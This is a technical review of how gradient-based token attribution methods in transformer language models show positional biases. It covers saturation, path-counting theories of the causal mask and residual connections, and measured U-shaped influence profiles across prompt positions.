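# Positional and long-context biases in gradient-based token attribution

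## Background: token scores, prompts and positions

Token attribution assigns each token of a language model's input a score for how much it contributed to a given output. A token is the unit of text a model works on, usually a word or part of one. Gradient-based methods compute the score from the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. Prompt writers and researchers use these scores to find out which words influenced an answer. However, the scores depend on a token's position as well as its identity. In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, scores are high for the last few tokens and often for the first, and the relevant words receive a smaller share of the total as the prompt gets longer. This pattern may partly reflect how the model uses its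 input and partly be an artifact of the attribution method.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a prompt in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*. It begins with a system prompt, a standing instruction, in this case to give short, direct answers. A long essay about quiet places and earplugs follows, interrupted by one unrelated sentence: "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'." The prompt ends with a question about the password, and the next token should be "Yin".

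Tests of this kind were first used to test memory. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) describes an older form, due to Mohtashami and Jaggi, in which a six-digit passkey is hidden in repetitive filler. Almost all language models can find it as long as the text fits their effective context window. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) hides five random characters at controlled depths in public-domain books. The code is new for every sample, so the model has to take it from the prompt rather than from training. The task is useful for attribution because, once Zhang and colleagues have checked that the model answers correctly, the answer must have come from a sentence whose location they know.

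A good attribution of the Hagazin prompt would put nearly all of its weight on the system prompt, the password sentence and the question, and almost none on the essay. Zhang and colleagues treat the essay as having no causal influence. This is slightly idealised, because deleting thousands of tokens changes many things inside a model and would likely shift the probability of "Yin" a little. But a map that puts most of the weight on the words about earplugs is still clearly wrong.

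### From the prompt to the next token

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the decoder-only transformer, the GPT-like design that generates text one token at a time. A lookup table turns the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ into embedding vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and a stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately.

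An attention block consists of several heads. In each head, position $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, every position $j$ has a key vector $k_j$, and a softmax turns their dot products into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad j \le i,$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head collects a value vector from each position in proportion to these weights and writes the sum to position $i$. The weights must add up to one even when nothing in the prompt is worth attending to, and the surplus tends to collect on a few tokens, the attention sinks. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask: a position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The vector at position 50 is therefore the same whatever text comes after it.

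Each block adds its output to the vector that entered it, through a residual connection. This gives each position's original embedding a direct path to the top of the stack, but the path stays at that position. At the top, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an output matrix to get one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the Hagazin prompt, the last position is the colon after "Your answer is". Information from the password sentence can reach that colon only through attention, in one or more steps.

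Apart from the mask, nothing in the attention formula depends on word order, so models add a positional encoding. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so their dot product depends on the distance between them. Attention with linear biases (ALiBi) subtracts a penalty from each attention score, and the penalty is proportional to the distance between query and key.

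### Three scores from one derivative

Let $f(x)$ be a single number that the model computes from the embeddings $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, for instance the logit or the log-probability of "Yin". Its derivative with respect to one embedding, $\nabla_{x_i} f$, is a vector with as many entries as the embedding, and a score for the token has to reduce it to one number. The gradient norm takes its length:

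$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert_p .$$

The usual choices are the Euclidean length ($p = 2$) and the sum of absolute values ($p = 1$). *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the latter, with the log-probability of the whole generated text as $f$, and sums the scores over the tokens of a sentence or passage. For the Euclidean case, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) show in *Jacobian Scopes* that, among all tiny changes of the same size to $x_i$, the largest shift in the output equals the size of the change times the gradient norm. The norm therefore measures how sensitive the output is to this embedding. It has no sign, so it does not show whether the token counts for or against "Yin". It is also fast to compute, because one backward pass scores every token at once. In one example on a single graphics card, that pass took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 for the forward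 pass.

Input × gradient is the dot product of the embedding with its derivative:

$$I_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(x).$$

It approximates the answer to a different question, namely how much the output would fall if the embedding became the zero vector. To see this, expand $f$ around the real input. For a change $\delta$ to embedding $i$ alone,

$$f(x + \delta) = f(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H_i\, \delta + \dots,$$

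where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Zeroing the embedding means $\delta = -x_i$. Writing $x_{i \to 0}$ for the prompt after this change,

$$f(x) - f(x_{i \to 0}) = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, x_i^\top H_i\, x_i + \dots$$

The first term on the right is input × gradient, and the rest is its error. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, apply the same first-order estimate to any activation inside a model and any replacement value, a technique called attribution patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces the leading part of the error to curvature along the direction of the change, which the term with $H_i$ measures. If the output curves between the real embedding and zero, the slope at the real embedding gives a poor estimate of the change in output.

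Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replace the single slope by an average of slopes along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

These scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. They divide the whole difference in $f$ between the baseline and the prompt among the tokens, so they depend on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings for text, although they concede that these correspond to no real text. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path approximates the integral, and each point requires a gradient computation.

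### Saturation

Plain gradients fail most clearly where the output has stopped changing with the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays constant. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so both the gradient norm and input × gradient are zero, even though setting $x$ to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

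Input × gradient can be almost as inaccurate for a smoother function. Take the sigmoid $s(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, whose slope is $s(z)(1 - s(z))$. At $z = 6$, the output is 0.9975 and the slope is 0.0025, so input × gradient is 6 × 0.0025, or about 0.015. Setting $z$ to zero lowers the output from 0.9975 to 0.5, a drop of 0.4975, which is more than thirty times the estimate. At $z = 1$, where the curve is steeper, the estimate of 0.197 is reasonably close to the true drop of 0.231.

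With an exact integral, integrated gradients recover the full 0.4975, because the path from 0 to 6 crosses the steep part of the curve. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes the plain gradient as the slope at the last point of this path, which is the least informative point in a saturated model. Approximating the integral with ten equal steps, using the slope at the end of each, gives 0.42, and a hundred steps give 0.49.

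Input × gradient can also overestimate an effect. The shifted curve $s(z - 6)$ is steepest at $z = 6$, where its slope is 0.25 and input × gradient is 1.5. That is about three times the true drop of 0.4975 and more than the function's whole range. A gradient map can therefore inflate the scores of some tokens while missing others.

The sigmoid example applies directly to attention. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, the attention weight on that position is exactly a sigmoid of the dot product between key and query. In Pythia-12B, an open language model, they found many keys and queries whose replacement changed the output a lot even though the first-order estimate ranked them low. Many of these involved large changes in attention. They also found that the estimate can miss a component when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a small error in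 either effect can then outweigh their sum. Their scores are for internal components rather than input tokens, but the derivative with respect to an embedding passes through the same softmaxes. A head that attends to "Yin" with a weight of 0.9975 is saturated in this way. The answer may depend on that attention, but a small change to the key barely reduces it. Some gradient still reaches the token through its value vector, so saturation distorts the token's score but doesn't necessarily reduce it to zero.

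### Taking text away

The alternative to a derivative is to change the prompt and run the model again. Ablation scores a token by

$$A_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without token $i$. "Without" can mean several things. Ferrando and colleagues describe deletion, which shortens the prompt and changes the distances between the tokens on either side of the gap. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, put a padding token in the gap, which keeps every other token in place.

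On long prompts the unit is usually larger than a token. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, divide the context $C$ into sources $s_1, s_2, \dots$, such as sentences, paragraphs or documents, and define the leave-one-out (LOO) score of a source as the drop in the log-probability of the model's response $R$ to a query $Q$:

$$LOO_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}).$$

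Ablating each source separately takes one forward pass for the full context and one more per source. Some methods avoid running every ablation by fitting a simple surrogate model to a sample of them. Ablation doesn't rely on a linear approximation, so the saturation described above is not a problem. However, a prompt with text removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may then fall because the input is unusual rather than because the removed text mattered.

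Scores from different methods can disagree even when every method works perfectly, so a disagreement does not by itself prove that one of them is faulty. Sundararajan and colleagues mention the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero. Input × gradient and integrated gradients both give $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, because the output equals the smaller input. Ablation gives each a score of 1, because zeroing either one brings the output to zero. The Hagazin prompt has a somewhat similar structure, since the answer needs both the password sentence and the question.

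### Two meanings of positional bias

"Positional bias" can mean that a model depends more on text in some positions than in others. It can also mean that a score exaggerates the model's dependence on some positions, and only this second kind is an attribution error.

Suppose that removing the password sentence lowers the log-probability of "Yin" by 6 when the sentence is near the end of the prompt, and by 3 when it is in the middle. The model then relies on the sentence half as much in the middle, so the sentence's attribution score should also be half as large there. If the score is instead a tenth as large, it makes the model look more position-dependent than it is, and the gap between a half and a tenth comes from the attribution method.

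Some models do have positional preferences. When Zhang and colleagues put three contradictory passwords into one prompt, the models consistently answered with the first. An attribution that gives the first of the three sentences the highest score is therefore correct.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) give evidence in *Explanation Bias is a Product* that positional bias comes partly from the attribution method. They trained two classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, on strings of 20 common words or punctuation marks with random labels, so that position carried no information about the label. They then recorded the position of the top-scoring token under each of six attribution methods. In five of six combinations of model and dataset, the plain gradient's positional pattern differed most from those of the other methods. For BERT on strings of periods and commas, the plain gradient's distance from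 an even spread was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for integrated gradients. They argue that if the model were the only source of bias, all methods would show the same bias.

That argument shows that the choice of method matters, but not that the plain gradient is wrong. A classifier that has learned nothing useful still computes some function of its input, and that function may well be more sensitive to the first token than to the tenth. An even spread of scores is correct only if the function is equally sensitive to every position. Both models are also encoders, in which every position can attend to earlier and later text, so the result applies at best loosely to decoder-only models.

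Sun and colleagues tested decoder-only models on prompts with two competing passages. Ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage and attention-based scores the earlier one, even after the passages were swapped. In the longer prompts, ablation and integrated gradients often ranked the second passage higher even when the answer had come from the first. This looks like a fault of the methods, though a passage can affect an answer's score without having supplied the answer. Sun and colleagues name the model's sensitivity to position and the method's way of measuring as possible causes, and leave separating them to later work. Their result is also a reason not to treat ablation as ground truth by definition.

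Sundararajan and colleagues also faced this problem in 2017, when they could not think of an empirical test that would separate a model's errors from the attribution method's errors or from the side effects of altering the input. The Hagazin prompt makes this somewhat easier because an experimenter can move the password sentence to different depths while keeping every other word the same. At each depth, the experimenter can check whether the model still answers "Yin", how far the answer's probability drops without the sentence, and whether the attribution score tracks that drop.

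## Why the architecture gives gradients a shape over positions

Moving the password sentence through the Hagazin essay changes the sentence's gradient score even though its words stay the same. Some of this change comes from the transformer's architecture, because the derivatives for early and late embeddings pass through different connections. This difference exists even before training. The causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the output, while residual connections give the last token a direct route. Some positional encodings also shift weight towards recent tokens.

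### The gradient as a sum over paths

Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, starting from the embedding $h_i^{(0)} = x_i$. A layer with one attention head and no feed-forward block computes

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W h_j^{(l-1)},$$

where the matrix $W$ combines the head's value and output projections. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, splits the derivative of this step into three terms:

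$$J^{(l)}_{ij} = \frac{\partial h_i^{(l)}}{\partial h_j^{(l-1)}} = \delta_{ij} I + a_{ij} W + S_{ij}.$$

The first term comes from the residual connection and is the identity matrix when $i = j$ and zero otherwise. The second term comes from the value pathway. A change to the vector at position $j$ alters what position $i$ receives from it, in proportion to the attention weight. The third term comes from the score pathway, through which the same change alters the attention weights. This pathway runs through the softmax, so it is the term that shrinks when attention saturates.

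The chain rule multiplies these derivatives across all $H$ layers. Multiplying out the product gives one term for every path from the embedding at position $j$ to the last position $n$:

$$\frac{\partial h_n^{(H)}}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{j = p_0 \le p_1 \le \dots \le p_H = n} J^{(H)}_{p_H p_{H-1}} \cdots J^{(1)}_{p_1 p_0}.$$

A path lists the position that the signal occupies after each layer. At each layer the signal can stay where it is or move to a later position, but the causal mask prevents it from moving to an earlier one.

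To isolate the effect of position, the theories below replace the matrices by plain numbers. They drop the score pathway and treat $W$ as the same gain everywhere. Each layer then becomes a matrix

$$R^{(l)} = (1 - \lambda_l) I + \lambda_l A^{(l)},$$

where $A^{(l)}$ contains the attention weights and $\lambda_l$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the layer's output that comes from attention. The last row of the product $R^{(H)} \cdots R^{(1)}$ gives each token's influence on the final position, and its entries add up to one. This is attention rollout with residual connections. Feed-forward blocks add no routes between positions, although they can strengthen or weaken a signal along the way. The largest simplification is probably the sign. Real paths carry vectors that can cancel, whereas rollout only ever adds positive numbers.

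With fixed attention weights, the simplified network is linear in the embeddings, so setting an embedding to zero would change the output in proportion to the same path weight that determines the gradient. To that extent, the positional shape is a property of the model and would also appear in an ablation.

### Four tokens and two layers

The smallest useful case has four tokens, two layers and uniform causal attention, in which every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions. Row $i$ of $A$ then has $1/i$ in its first $i$ entries:

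$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After one layer without residual connections, the last position has collected a quarter of its input from each token, so the profile is flat. With two layers, the first token can reach the last position through an intermediate stop at any of the four positions. The step from token 1 to stop $k$ has weight $1/k$, and the step from there to the last position has weight $1/4$. Its total influence is

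$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 0.521.$$

Paths from the second token can pass only through positions 2, 3 or 4, for a total weight of 0.271, and the third token gets 0.146. The last token has a single path, with weight $1/4 \times 1/4$, or 0.063. Early tokens get more weight because they have more paths, and because some of those paths go through early positions, which divide their attention among fewer tokens.

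If half of each layer's weight goes through the residual path, a quarter of the total skips attention in both layers and stays at the last token. Half of the total passes through attention in exactly one layer, which spreads it evenly over the four tokens. The remaining quarter passes through attention twice and follows the profile above. The last token therefore receives $0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.063 = 0.391$, and the first receives $0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.521 = 0.255$. The second and third tokens receive 0.193 and 0.161, so the profile is U-shaped.

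| Four-token network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Two layers, half residual | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| Two layers, half residual, distance penalty | 0.080 | 0.126 | 0.207 | 0.588 |
| Ten layers, half residual | 0.874 | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.009 |

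Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that the first two shifts hold well beyond this example. Their one assumption about attention is that, for any cutoff $k$, later positions give the first $k$ tokens no larger a share than earlier positions do. Under this assumption, an extra layer never lowers the first $k$ tokens' share of influence, and a stronger residual path never raises it. The assumption holds almost exactly in the averaged attention of the pretrained models they examined. In the RoPE models, about 0.42 per cent of the comparisons violated it, by very small amounts.

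### The pull of recent tokens

The fourth row of the table adds an ALiBi-style penalty, with a slope chosen so that each further step back halves the attention weight. The last token's share rises to 0.588 and the first token's falls to 0.080, so the left arm of the U disappears. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove more generally that any additive bias favouring recent keys moves influence towards the end of the prompt, provided the attention without the bias meets their assumption.

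In deeper networks the penalty competes with the growing number of paths. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, calculate the outcome for attention without residual connections. Between two tokens at distance $x$ there are $\binom{t+x}{x}$ paths through $t+1$ layers. For 24 layers and a prompt of 2,048 tokens, that comes to more than $10^{53}$ paths from the first token to the last position, against one path from the last token. A penalty with slope $m$ reduces the weight of every path across that distance by a factor of $e^{-mx}$, so the influence is proportional, up to bounded constants, to

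$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}.$$

This expression peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m - 1)$ from the end. The peak moves towards the start of the prompt with more layers and towards the end with a steeper penalty. With the halving penalty and two layers, the predicted peak is one token before the last. This matches the four-token network, whose profile without residual connections is 0.185, 0.236, 0.295, 0.284. A slope of only 0.01 in a 32-layer network would put the peak about 3,100 tokens back, so in most prompts it would fall on the first token.

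RoPE is harder to analyse because it adds no fixed penalty. Wu and colleagues analyse the case where a model relies on its most slowly rotating dimensions and the queries and keys start out nearly aligned. Attention then decays exponentially with $(d\theta)^2$, where $d$ is the distance in tokens and $\theta$ is the rotation angle per token. At a typical angle of 1/10,000, a distance of 1,000 tokens gives $(0.1)^2 = 0.01$ in the exponent, which barely reduces attention.

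They also trained small attention-only networks to look up the label of one item among eight, with the correct item equally likely to be at any position. Deeper networks were more accurate when the correct item came first, whichever positional encoding they used. The ALiBi-style penalty weakened this preference more than RoPE did, as the theory predicts.

### Collapse onto the first token

Wu and colleagues prove that, without residual connections, the first token's share of cumulative attention tends to one as the number of layers grows, while every other token's share shrinks exponentially. The proof uses two facts. The first position can attend only to itself, so a path traced back to it never leaves. As long as the model's weights stay bounded, softmax gives every visible position at least some minimum attention $\varepsilon$, so each layer passes a further fraction of the remaining influence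 to the first token. In the four-token network, the first token's share is 0.521 after two layers, 0.846 after four and 0.997 after ten.

If the mask limits each position to a fixed window of recent tokens, the influence still converges on the first token, but more slowly. If the mask makes the first $K$ tokens visible to all positions, including each other, those $K$ tokens end up sharing the influence. Attention sinks also appear at these positions, but path counting doesn't fully explain them.

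Real models do not have collapsed profiles, and Wu and colleagues name this mismatch as an open problem. Adding residual connections is the obvious fix, but a fixed residual share only delays the collapse, which matters because current models have dozens of layers. In the table's last row, ten layers with half residual weight leave 0.874 on the first token and 0.009 on the last, and the U shape that was clear after two layers is gone.

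### The profile of an untrained network

Chowdhury works out the shape for an untrained network with any number of layers. Random queries and keys have dot products near zero, so attention is close to uniform. The score pathway is also weaker than the value pathway by a factor of order $1/\sqrt{d_h}$, which is about an eighth for heads of 64 dimensions and approaches zero as heads get wider. The network therefore behaves approximately like the four-token example, with uniform causal attention over a long prompt.

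Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length, so the last token is at $x = 1$. Without residual connections, the density of influence after $H$ layers is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!} \left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

Chowdhury obtains this by repeated integration, but a probabilistic argument gives the same answer. Under uniform attention, a path traced backwards from the last token moves at each layer from its current position $y$ to a point between 0 and $y$, with all points equally likely. Each layer therefore multiplies the position by a random fraction between 0 and 1, and the path's starting point $x$ is the product of $H$ such fractions. The negative logarithm of each fraction has an exponential distribution, and the density of their sum, converted back to $x$, is the formula above. The density is flat for one layer and $\ln(1/x)$ for two. With two layers,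 the four quarters of the prompt hold 0.597, 0.250, 0.119 and 0.034 of the influence, fairly close to the four-token values. With 24 layers, the typical path starts near $e^{-24}$ of the way into the prompt, which is the first token in any prompt of realistic length.

With a constant attention share $\alpha$ in every layer, the density becomes

$$\rho_H(x) = (1-\alpha)^H\, \delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H} \binom{H}{r} \alpha^r (1-\alpha)^{H-r}\, \frac{1}{(r-1)!} \left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{r-1}.$$

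The first term is a spike at the last token and comes from the path that takes the residual connection in every layer. The sum covers the paths that use attention in $r$ of the $H$ layers.

The depth of the valley depends heavily on $\alpha$. Chowdhury describes the middle of the prompt as a dead zone of order $1/(H-1)!$, but that factor comes from the formula without residual connections. With 24 layers and $\alpha = 0.1$, the full formula gives a density of 0.46 at the midpoint, nearly half that of an even spread. Paths that use attention only once or twice account for most of this. The spike holds 0.08 of all influence, about 350 times as much as one middle token in a 2,048-token prompt. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the spike holds only $6 \times 10^{-8}$ of the influence, about the same as one middle token. An untrained network therefore has a pronounced right arm only if attention contributes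 a small share of each layer's output.

Chowdhury tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, an open model with 24 layers, using random weights and prompts of 2,048 tokens. The score was the gradient norm for the sum of all logits. The measured and predicted profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99, but this is a lenient test, since any curve that falls steadily and then jumps at the last token would also correlate highly. The Wasserstein distance, a stricter measure, was 0.02. It is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other. Untrained GPT-2 models with 12 and 24 layers also had U-shaped profiles, although they use a different positional encoding.

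Removing RoPE from the untrained network left the profile almost unchanged, again with a rank correlation of 0.99, because a random query has no preferred direction and rotating it doesn't change the distribution of its dot products with the keys. Chowdhury concludes from this that engineering work on positional encodings, including ALiBi, treats only a symptom, which goes further than the experiment supports. The symmetry argument doesn't apply to ALiBi, whose penalty affects untrained networks too, as the four-token example shows. It also fails for RoPE after training, when queries and keys are no longer independent.

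### After pretraining

Chowdhury then compared the untrained network with the pretrained version of Qwen2-0.5B, averaging over 200 texts from a question-answering dataset. The U-shape remained after pretraining, but the ratio of its highest to its lowest point rose from about 100 to about 1,000. The peak at the end also spread over the last 10 to 15 per cent of tokens, whereas in the formula influence falls until the second-last token, so the right arm is only one token wide. Pretraining apparently deepened the valley and widened the right arm, so the untrained profile accounts for only part of the trained one.

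The pretrained profile also had sharp local spikes. To find their cause, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, so that a new document began at positions 300, 600 and so on in every prompt. The pretrained model had spikes at those positions and the untrained one did not, so pretraining had made the model especially sensitive to tokens where the content changes abruptly. The first words of a pasted document can therefore receive a high attribution score whether or not they bear on the answer.

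Chowdhury trained a fresh copy of the network for 100 steps on 50 documents and measured the gradient on ten others. Spikes appeared within about 50 steps, and the valley became deeper relative to the last token. This gives a rough idea of when the spikes arise, but real pretraining is much longer, so the run is weak evidence about whether more or different training could fill the valley.

### Mixing weights measured layer by layer

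Herasimchyk and colleagues let the attention share $\lambda_l$ differ between layers and measure it in trained models. If $r$ is the residual stream entering a layer's attention block and $a$ is the attention output added to it, they set

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert r + a \rVert + \lVert a \rVert - \lVert r \rVert}{2 \lVert r + a \rVert}.$$

This averages two measures of attention's contribution, the length of its output and the amount by which it lengthens the stream. If $r$ has length 10 and $a$ has length 2 at a right angle to $r$, $\lambda$ is 0.11. The measurement uses the forward pass and no gradients.

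When the share $\lambda_l$ varies between layers, the collapse depends on the sum of the shares. Herasimchyk and colleagues assume bounded weights, as Wu and colleagues did, and require any positional penalty to be bounded too. In an infinitely deep network, all influence then ends up on the first token if the shares add up to infinity. If their sum is finite, every token keeps some of its influence on its own position. In the four-token network, a constant share of one half leaves the last token with $(5/8)^H$ of the influence, which tends to zero. If the share starts at one half and halves with every layer, the shares add up to one, and the last token keeps at least 0.418 of the influence however many layers follow.

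Real models have finitely many layers, so the theorem cannot be used to classify one as collapsing or not. In practice, it implies that the total amount of mixing matters more than the number of layers. Eighty layers that each add a little attention can leave more influence on late tokens than ten layers that add a lot.

To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues compared rollouts with measured gradient norms in ten pretrained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three collections of text. They took the gradient of the probability of the predicted next token and averaged it at each position. For the ALiBi models, the rollout used only the mask and the distance penalty, with no information about the text. RoPE has nothing to rotate without content, so the rollouts for RoPE models used attention contributions averaged over many texts. The distances below are Wasserstein distances as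 a fraction of the prompt's length.

| Comparison with measured gradients | Attention only ($\lambda = 1$) | Fixed half ($\lambda = 0.5$) | Measured $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens, mean of 30 model-dataset settings | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 tokens, RoPE models | 0.67–0.76 | 0.55–0.74 | 0.04–0.12 |
| 2,048 tokens, ALiBi models | 0.45–0.82 | 0.15–0.49 | 0.07–0.16 |

In a 256-token prompt, a distance of 0.62 means that influence is misplaced by about 158 positions on average. With measured shares, the error falls to about 23 positions. The measured shares gave the best fit in all 30 settings and in every model at 2,048 tokens. Profiles from blanking out single tokens lay close to the gradient profiles, so the target was not specific to gradients.

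A fixed share of one half does little better than having no residual connections because, as in the ten-layer example, it sends nearly everything to the first token over 28 to 80 layers. At 2,048 tokens, the result varies more between models. For the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, which uses ALiBi, the fixed half came within 0.15 of the measured profile and the measured shares came within 0.14. The gap is much wider in deeper ALiBi models. For the 30-billion-parameter MPT, it was 0.45 with the fixed half and 0.07 with the measured shares.

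These comparisons rule out one half as a universal constant, but they don't show that the share must vary from layer to layer. Both baselines use a large constant, and a small one such as 0.1 might do much better. The fit also depends on how one measures the share. When Herasimchyk and colleagues divided the length of the attention output by the sum of the two lengths, the mean distance across the ten models on one dataset rose from 0.10 to 0.24. The distance rose from 0.12 to 0.48 for the largest Qwen2.5 model but fell from 0.13 to 0.04 for the smaller BLOOM model.

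An intervention gives more direct evidence that the balance between attention and the residual path shapes the gradient. In six models, Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2. They predicted the new influence profile from measurements on the unmodified model, then compared the influence of the first 26 and last 26 positions before and after the change. Weaker attention should shift influence towards the end, and stronger attention towards the start. All 24 changes had the predicted sign, although four of the confidence intervals included zero.

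The predicted sizes of the changes were less accurate than their signs. Scaling attention by 0.8 in the 7-billion-parameter MPT raised the share of the last 26 positions by 1.6 percentage points, compared with a predicted 8.9. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the rise was 2.2 points, compared with a predicted 5.3. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the shortfall to changes in later attention patterns, which their prediction holds fixed. Any theory in which attention carries influence from earlier tokens would predict the same signs, so the test supports the general mechanism more than the formula for $\lambda$.

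### How much follows from the architecture

The three forces do not guarantee a U. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a counterexample with three tokens. The second token gives 0.99 of its attention to itself and 0.01 to the first. The third gives 0.98 to the second and 0.01 each to the first and itself. This pattern obeys the causal mask, gives every visible token some attention and satisfies their assumption about ordering. In a continuous-depth version of the network with a total mixing of 2, the three tokens have influence 0.020, 0.842 and 0.138. The middle token dominates because both it and the last token attend almost entirely to it. A head that fetches "Yin" from the middle of the Hagazin essay does something similar. The architecture therefore tends to produce its shape in averages over many texts, but learned attention can override it on a particular prompt.

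Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general model that includes feed-forward blocks. They find that neither the causal mask nor the residual path forces a U-shaped profile by itself. The mask makes extra sensitivity to early tokens possible. The residual path preserves but doesn't create a bias towards the end. The output already has this bias when the model reads its prediction from the last position. They prove that sensitivity is higher at both ends than in the middle only under conditions on the channels' strengths and correlations. The correlations matter because the channels' contributions are vectors, so two strong ones can partly cancel.

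Chowdhury objects that Herasimchyk and colleagues measure their mixing weights in pretrained models, which makes their claim of an architectural bias partly circular. The objection is fair about where the weights come from, since training determines how large the attention outputs are, and the RoPE rollouts also use learned attention. But it doesn't undermine the fit to measured gradients, because the influence profiles aren't used to set the weights. Chowdhury's formula gives the profile before training, with a right arm one token wide, while the results with measured weights show that a few averaged quantities reproduce most of the broader profile that exists after training.

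Training data may also shape that later profile. When Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on examples whose answers were always in the first or last position, the networks with positional encodings became least accurate for answers in the middle. This dip did not appear when the answers were spread evenly or were always in one position. If writers tend to put important information at the beginning and end of a text, a language model could learn to rely less on the middle regardless of its architecture.

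## Positional profiles measured in trained models

The theories above predict averages over many texts. To compare them with a trained model, researchers score every token in a large set of prompts and average the scores at each position. In most language models, this positional profile peaks at both ends of the prompt. Its exact shape also depends on how researchers average the scores, which output they differentiate and where in the text the model makes its prediction.

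### From scores to a profile

Herasimchyk and colleagues start from $g_j(x)$, the gradient norm at position $j$ of prompt $x$ for the probability of the predicted next token. They average the norms over all prompts and then divide by the total, so that the profile sums to one:

$$q(j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[g_j(x)]}{\sum_k \mathbb{E}_x[g_k(x)]}.$$

Herasimchyk and colleagues cut every text to the same number of tokens and discard texts that are too short. Otherwise, position 200 could be the end of one prompt and the middle of another.

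Averaging before normalising gives more weight to prompts with large gradients. Suppose one three-token prompt has gradient norms of 8, 1 and 1, and another has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging first gives a profile of 0.74, 0.10 and 0.16. Normalising each prompt before averaging gives 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45.

When the output is a probability, gradients tend to be small on prompts where the model is confident. If only two next tokens are plausible, the gradient of the probability $p$ equals $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between their logits. That factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so an undecided prompt counts about 25 times as much as a confident one, other things being equal. A profile that averages these gradients therefore mostly describes prompts on which the model is uncertain, and a password question that it answers with near certainty would hardly affect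 the result.

In a profile, an effect of words can also look like an effect of position. Articles and web pages often open with names and titles. If a model is sensitive to names wherever they occur, the average score at the first few positions will be high for that reason alone. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, avoid this by moving a ten-word window through a text, one word at a time, and scoring each window as a separate prompt. A given word is tenth in one window, ninth in the next, and eventually first. They drop the words near the ends of the text that don't appear at all ten positions, so every position's average covers the same words.

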